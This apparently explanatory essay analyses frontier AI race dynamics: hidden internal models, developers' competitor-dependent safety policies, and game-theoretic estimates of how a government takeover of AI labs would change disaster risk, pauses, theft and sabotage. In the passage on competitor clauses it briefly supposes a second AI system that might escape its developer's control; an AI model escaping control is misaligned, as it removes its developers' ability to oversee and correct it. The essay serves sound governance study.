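Developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The paper gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. That is as long as GPT-5.5's apparent lead over Opus 4.7.

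For other models, the dates of outside tests give a minimum for how long the developer had the model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of such dates, records that METR received a version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release. OpenAI must have had the model for longer, but the dates don't show how much longer. They also can't reveal models that a company never releases. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its index may understate the gap.

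Chinese developers presumably test their models before release too, so the gap between the United States and China would change only by the difference between the two delays, not by the full six weeks. Among American companies, the same uncertainty is large enough to hide which one is ahead.

As evidence that internal and public capabilities differ, Fudenberg and Koh cite METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies. METR found that these agents did significant engineering work (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). A hidden model can therefore help its developer build the next one while rivals are still studying the developer's last release.

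METR's access didn't tell the companies much about each other, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. A reader commenting on the report also pointed out a footnote in which METR acknowledges that a company could leave the process silently at any time. This restraint may have been necessary to get companies to take part, but it limits what such assessments can do for pacing. If a rival sped up, each company would need to find out within the longest lag that pacing can tolerate. METR argues that evaluators could assess a whole company periodically instead of waiting for each release, which would help if they told the other companies what they found.

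Caution can also increase secrecy, because a developer that spends longer testing a model leaves its rivals uninformed for longer. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against large delays, partly because AI could then advance faster than society can understand it and react. A developer could avoid this trade-off by announcing test results while holding back the model, although rivals might not believe the results.

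Governments know more than companies do. For its July assessment, CAISI tested several American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. It could also download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers. A Chinese institute could do the same with Chinese models, but would ordinarily have to study closed American models through services that restrict their use. The leader's government is therefore probably better informed about the gap than the laggard's.

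### Written policies that depend on competitors

Several developers' safety policies take competitors into account. Anthropic's resembles the Armstrong rule most closely. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

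The model's leader becomes gradually more careful as the gap grows, while the policy depends on whether a lead is "significant". Anthropic also has to judge its lead without seeing its rivals' internal models. If it suspects that a rival is hiding a better one, it may decide that it has no significant lead and continue development, even if it is well ahead. In that case, better information would make a pause more likely. A company six months ahead of every Chinese developer may still have no significant lead if another American company is only weeks behind.

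Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against a short delay to finish a particular test, because that delay might be shorter than the company's lead.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 depended on what a rival did rather than on its position in the race. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

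Two companies that both kept this last promise couldn't go on undercutting each other on safety, as rivals can in the Armstrong model. But both could cut their precautions almost to nothing if a third developer took none.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month put a model in its highest risk category only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A rival's earlier release could therefore lower Meta's estimate of the danger from its own model.

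These clauses assume that a second dangerous system adds little risk once the first is available. Anthropic gave this reason in its October 2024 policy, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The argument is reasonable for deliberate misuse, since a criminal can choose the least protected model. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a second system that might escape its developer's control is a new source of danger whatever the first developer did.

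Open-weight models could make such clauses apply often. AISI points out that anyone with a copy of a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. If open-weight models keep matching closed ones within four to seven months, a developer could find a competing model with weak safeguards soon after most of its own advances. It might relax its own safeguards each time, unless it strictly applied the condition about overall risk.

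American officials use a similar argument about China. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours replies that China keeps up only with American help, above all chips. If that is right, the United States could protect its lead by restricting chips and use some of the time for safety. Such restrictions wouldn't protect one American company's lead over another, because both can buy the same chips.

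The policies show that some developers openly make their caution depend on their rivals, but they are weak evidence of how much a close race would reduce caution. A company can rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did, or interpret a word such as "significant" to suit itself. Companies also face courts, customers and investors, and usually have less to fear from losing than a state does. A state racing for its security might follow a harsher rule and never publish it.

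## What a visible government takeover would reveal, worked through the models

A government that took over a leading AI project would reveal a gap in capabilities, but it could also widen that gap, reduce the number of competitors, frighten the rival, make the end of the race look closer and then hide the project from view. Each of these effects changes a different input to the race models, and some raise the risk while others lower it.

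### The takeovers under discussion

At the end of 2026, Americans are debating a full takeover of AI companies, but the government isn't planning one. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies. He expects smaller steps, such as equity stakes, subsidies and control over the supply of computing power. He also notes reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time 50 percent tax payable in shares, which would give a public fund voting rights and board seats. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this not "super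 likely on the current trajectory".

For now, the US government mostly coordinates. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that AI companies met in December with the US officials behind the new Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to keep the country in the lead. The companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

A rival state would learn little from any of this, because a shareholding doesn't combine several companies' computing power or show what an unreleased model can do. The calculations below cover a much larger step, in which a government openly merges its leading AI companies into one project.

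### A wider gap

In the earlier example, the leader had a capability of 1.6 and the laggard 1.4, in a race where capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1. Suppose that pooling several companies' computing power and staff raises the leader to 2.0. The table gives the risk of disaster in the Armstrong model, in which luck plays no part, and in the Emery-Xu model with a decisiveness of 4. The figures for a pooled leader and for the lower enmity are new calculations.

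| Situation | Without luck | With luck |
|---|---|---|
| Gap hidden, enmity 1 | 20% | 2% |
| Gap revealed, enmity 1 | 80% | 48% |
| Gap revealed, leader pooled to 2.0, enmity 1 | 40% | 35% |
| Gap revealed, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 3% |
| Gap revealed, leader pooled to 2.0, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 3% |

If luck plays no part in the race, disclosure alone raises the risk from 20 percent to 80 percent. Pooling resources triples the gap, from 0.2 to 0.6, and so triples the leader's safety level, but the risk is still 40 percent, twice what it was before the takeover. The risk disappears only if enmity falls too. If luck does play a part, enmity matters far more than pooling. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 3 percent whether or not the leader pools its resources.

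A quiet merger would be safer than a public one in this example. If the leader reached 2.0 and neither side learned the gap, the leader would take full precautions under the private-information formula, so the risk without luck would be zero instead of 40 percent.

Pooling would also take time to work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading and a following country, and in it a project has to quadruple its research computing power to double its research speed. Merging three equal companies would therefore make research about 1.7 times as fast. The rival would learn about the existing gap on the day of the announcement, while the leader would need months to widen it. During those months the race would look more like the second row of the table than the third. A rival that expected the gap to grow would also have a reason to act before it did.

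### The leader's haste and the rival's gamble

The figures without luck measure only the leader's haste, and the leader has reason to hurry only if the rival would overtake a more careful leader. The break-even rule shows when it would. To overtake a pooled leader that takes full precautions, the rival at 1.4 would have to cut its safety level to just under 0.4. If its enmity is 1, conceding is worth nothing, so it will gamble. If its enmity is 0.5, conceding is worth 0.5, so it will concede. The rival switches from conceding to gambling at an enmity of 0.6.

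A takeover would reveal the gap only to the rival, and that could be more dangerous than both sides knowing it. Suppose the pooled leader wrongly believes that its rival is far behind and takes full precautions. A rival with an enmity of 1 can infer this, cut its safety level to just under 0.4 and win. The risk of disaster is then about 60 percent, compared with 40 percent if the leader had known about the rival and hurried. A government would therefore want good intelligence about the rival before revealing its own position.

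When the model includes luck, the risk with a pooled leader and an enmity of 1 is 35 percent. About 15 percentage points of that come from the leader's haste and about 20 from the rival's, even though the rival wins only about a third of the time.

### A more frightened rival

When luck plays no part in the race, only the laggard's enmity affects the leader's safety level, because the laggard decides whether overtaking is worthwhile. The effect of a takeover therefore depends on how much worse the laggard thinks it would be to lose to a government than to a company, not on how the leader's government feels about the laggard.

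The rival would probably think it much worse to lose to a government than to a company, since a government has an army and could use AI to strengthen it. Suppose the takeover raises the rival's enmity from 0.5 to 0.9. If the gap stays at 0.2, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.22, and the risk rises from 60 percent to 78 percent. If pooling widens the gap to 0.6, the safety level rises to 0.67 and the risk falls to 33 percent. As long as the leader still has to give up some safety to stay ahead, a takeover reduces the risk only if it increases the gap by a larger factor than it increases the rival's enmity.

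The leader's own attitude matters once luck plays a part. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This is a warning, not evidence of what any government has decided. But a company's managers answer to courts and customers for the risks they take, whereas a government could exempt its own project from the rules.

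### Fewer competitors

A merger would end the race between the merged companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed stock of resources among more firms speeds up the industry and raises the chance of doom if AGI arrives. Consolidation can therefore reduce the danger. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each firm can then do more safety work as well as move faster. A merger that pools resources might therefore improve safety if few competitors remain.

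Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a similar effect. Identical AI labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slower research leaves more time for safety work, so each month of delay reduces the danger. A lab accepts another month only if the reduction in danger exceeds a threshold of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the rate at which they discount the future, κ is how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

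| Number of labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

"Finish" here means an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate of the real risk. Gan also tries 25 percent, which greatly reduces the benefit of coordination.

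If three American labs and one foreign lab were racing, merging the American ones would leave two competitors and cut the risk from 81 percent to 53 percent. However, each lab in this model keeps its own computing power when the number of labs changes, so the table doesn't show the effect of pooling it. The model's formulas suggest that pooling would matter little. A lab's speed depends on the total computing power it gives to research, so a project with three times as much computing power could choose the same speed by giving research a third of the share. The number of rivals does change the speed a lab chooses.

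The Armstrong model is less encouraging when the foreign rival is the most hostile competitor. Suppose a second American company has a capability of 1.5 and an enmity of 0.3, and the foreign laggard has a capability of 1.4 and an enmity of 1. The rule for overtaking, applied to each rival separately, limits the leader's safety level to 0.33 against the American company but to 0.2 against the foreign one. Absorbing the American company would therefore not improve safety unless it also made the leader more capable.

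Another reason to doubt the benefit of a merger, according to *Should there be just one western AGI project*, is that several well-regulated Western projects might compete to be safer, at least if customers wanted safe systems and could recognise them. A merger would end that competition as well as the dangerous kind. But the essay also argues that a bigger American lead over China would weaken the incentive to race. If a merger would increase that lead, this is the strongest argument for one.

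### A public project that is careful

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also study "cautious public entry", in which a government starts a project that puts safety before speed. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could make private competitors more careful too, because they have less reason to hurry when a rival has credibly committed to go slowly.

A takeover differs from public entry because it replaces competitors instead of adding one. It would work only if the project was cautious, which seems doubtful if the government took it over to beat a rival. The rival would also need some way to see that caution.

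How much the rival would slow down is uncertain. In a race between three equal labs, Gan finds that if one cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two only reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50 percent to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that binds all three. With other prizes or more labs, a small slowdown by one lab can make its rivals speed up. But in an even race between two competitors, Gan's formula always predicts that a small slowdown by one makes the other slow down too. This prediction assumes that the competitors are companies that lose only money and that neither has a lead to protect.

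### A finish that looks closer

A rival might take the seizure of an AI company as a sign that the government expected a decisive breakthrough soon, since governments don't usually take over an industry because of something that might happen in 20 years. Both sides might then believe that a little extra effort would settle the race, which would raise its decisiveness.

Higher decisiveness could undo the benefit of pooling. In the model with luck, the pooled leader at 2.0 faces a 35 percent risk when decisiveness is 4 and enmity is 1. If the takeover raised decisiveness to 10, the risk would be 51 percent, slightly more than the 48 percent in the close race without pooling. The leader's safety level would fall from 0.78 to 0.57, and the rival's from 0.37 to 0.12.

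Gan's model shows the same problem. The contest between labs depends on κ, which is set so that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5. If a merger reduced three labs to two but doubled κ, a lab would accept another month of delay only if the delay reduced the danger by at least 9.5 percent. The threshold in the original three-lab race is 8.3 percent, so the two remaining labs would race faster than the three did.

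The government could limit this effect by giving a different reason for the takeover, such as safety or the public's share of the profits. But a rival would have little cause to believe it if the government also moved the project to a military site and stopped publishing.

### Secrecy after the takeover

*Triple Risk* predicts that an AI race will encourage secrecy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that competition between states pushes them to centralise AI development and tighten control over it, while mistrust prevents the checks that cooperation would need.

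Rivals now learn about American AI mainly by testing released models, and a secret government project might not release any. In that case, the announcement of a takeover would reveal the leader's capabilities once, and the rival would then have much less information than it has today. At first both sides would act on the capability gap that the announcement revealed. As that knowledge went out of date, the rival would have to guess the leader's capabilities and might greatly overestimate them, as the United States overestimated the number of Soviet missiles during the missile gap.

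Secrecy helps the leader by slowing the rival's progress. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the following country starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops, or about 20 months by the model's formula if no ideas spread. Gan assumes the six months and the 12 months, and derives the 81 percent from them.

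A longer lead gives the leader more time for safety work, but the leader may not use it that way, and the secrecy that protects the lead would also hide whether it did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, both sides can hold back only if hidden progress comes to light quickly enough. A state project kept secret for years would probably make this mutual restraint impossible.

### A pause that the rival can verify

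The government could instead use its control of the project to stop, and invite the rival to check that it has. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the size of the lead hardly affects whether the rival would stop too. With an enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.3, the rival stops only if the harm it fears is at least 3.4 times the benefit of a safe victory. Doubling the lead to 0.6 raises this threshold only to 3.6. Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers it to 1.6.

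A wider gap does make it safer for the leader to pause alone. Doubling the gap in this way cuts a racing rival's chance of winning from about 18 percent to 1 percent. This assumes that the leader takes more care during the pause but still makes some progress, since a leader that stopped entirely would eventually lose any lead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* examines how long two countries can sustain a full pause. Each watches for a secret restart by the other and needs time to respond if it finds one. The *response window* is how long the laggard would need to reach the leader's frozen level in secret. It shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years, because computing power keeps growing and a secret project could move faster each month.

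A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both sides did verified safety research during the pause, it could last 25.5 months. All of these are well short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed for 2035 to 2040.

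Secrecy before the pause would have opposing effects. If no ideas spread to the laggard, the window would stay long enough for about 26 months instead of 18.9, according to a new calculation using the paper's formulas. But if secrecy doubled the resources needed for inspections, there would be no agreement. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, though he cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections can reveal enough to threaten a country's security. A merged AI project with military uses would have a lot to hide from inspectors.

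### The predictions side by side

The table compares the models for five possible takeovers. "Wide" means wide enough that a rival with moderate enmity would rather concede than gamble.

| Takeover | Armstrong and Emery-Xu | Patent races | Stafford | Roussel | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lead revealed | Leader hurries; with luck, both do | Rival may quit if it can't get ahead | Little danger if rival understands its technology as well as leader | Both race unless they fear disaster enough | Leader may wait, then both pace |
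| Wide lead, moderate enmity | Rival concedes, or takes a small risk if luck matters | Rival quits | Rival waits | Leader pauses; rival may join | Leader may race on because waiting costs too much |
| Wide lead, high enmity | Leader hurries; with luck, rival gambles | Rival may fight on | Rival gambles if its existing system could win | Leader pauses; rival often races | No enmity in the model |
| Takeover, then secrecy | Leader more careful if neither side knows the gap | Rival carries on in hope | Not modelled | Pause may be easier if neither knows who leads | Pacing fails if progress stays hidden too long |
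| Takeover, then verifiable pause | Not modelled | Not modelled | Not modelled | Rival joins if it fears disaster enough | Both can pace, but may race instead |

The models agree most when the lead is wide and enmity is moderate. Even then, the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model may keep racing to protect its profits. A government that owned the project could choose to give up those profits, which a company with shareholders might not do.

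The two models differ most when the lead is narrow, because the leader can respond to its rival's moves in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in the Armstrong model. If the lead were narrow, whether the two sides could watch each other afterwards would therefore matter more than the announcement.

### Theft, sabotage and bargaining

Cutting corners and conceding aren't a rival's only choices. It could also steal the leader's technology, sabotage the project or negotiate.

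*Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A government might guard them better than a company does, but a merged project would put several companies' secrets within reach of a single theft. In the Armstrong model, a theft that lifted the rival from 1.4 to 1.8 would shrink the gap with a pooled leader back to 0.2. If both sides knew about it and enmity was 1, the risk would return to 80 percent. The Stafford model gives more reason for hope, because a laggard that understands its technology better can use it more safely. But stolen weights might not give the thief that understanding. The thief could run a powerful model without knowing what tests the developer had done or why it had rejected earlier versions.

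Sabotage could also close the gap. Fudenberg and Koh cite Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) for the idea that the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. A leader that expected to be attacked for going too far would have a reason to hold back, even with a large lead. A takeover might make the threat more relevant, since a single national project is easier to identify as a target than several competing companies.

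The race models leave out the outcome a saboteur wants, in which neither side builds the AI. If this outcome were worth v to the rival and a failed attempt carried no penalty, the rival would prefer sabotage to conceding whenever v was greater than (1 − e)s, which is the break-even rule with v in place of the rival's own safety level. With an enmity of e = 0.9 and a fully careful leader (s = 1), v would only have to exceed 0.1. The rival would therefore have a strong motive for sabotage even if it had no AI good enough to gamble with. Fear of retaliation would be the main deterrent, and an attack on a government's project might lead to war more easily than an attack on a company. Partial sabotage could also backfire, because reducing the pooled leader from 2.0 to 1.6 would make it hurry again.

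*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is generally in no state's interest, even the likely winner's, and that cooperation and deterrence are better choices. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and propose other forms of cooperation, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

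The Armstrong model suggests that a leader could make a generous offer without losing by it. With a pooled leader at 2.0, a rival at 1.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader hurries and wins, but its AI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. Its expected value is therefore 0.6, where a safe victory is worth 1. Suppose it instead takes full precautions and promises the rival 40 percent of the value of a safe victory. The rival would have to cut its safety level to just under 0.4 to overtake, so it does at least as well by accepting. The leader keeps 60 percent of a certain victory, worth the same 0.6, and the risk of disaster falls to zero. If the rival promised to share in the same way should it win, an offer of about 29 percent would be enough, and the leader would do better than by hurrying.

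A government is better placed than a company to make such an offer, because it can promise security as well as money. But the rival would have to believe that the leader would still pay after it had won and no longer had anything to fear. The technology-sharing deals that Stafford and Trager propose try to solve this by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat. A takeover that greatly widened the gap would make such a deal harder to reach.
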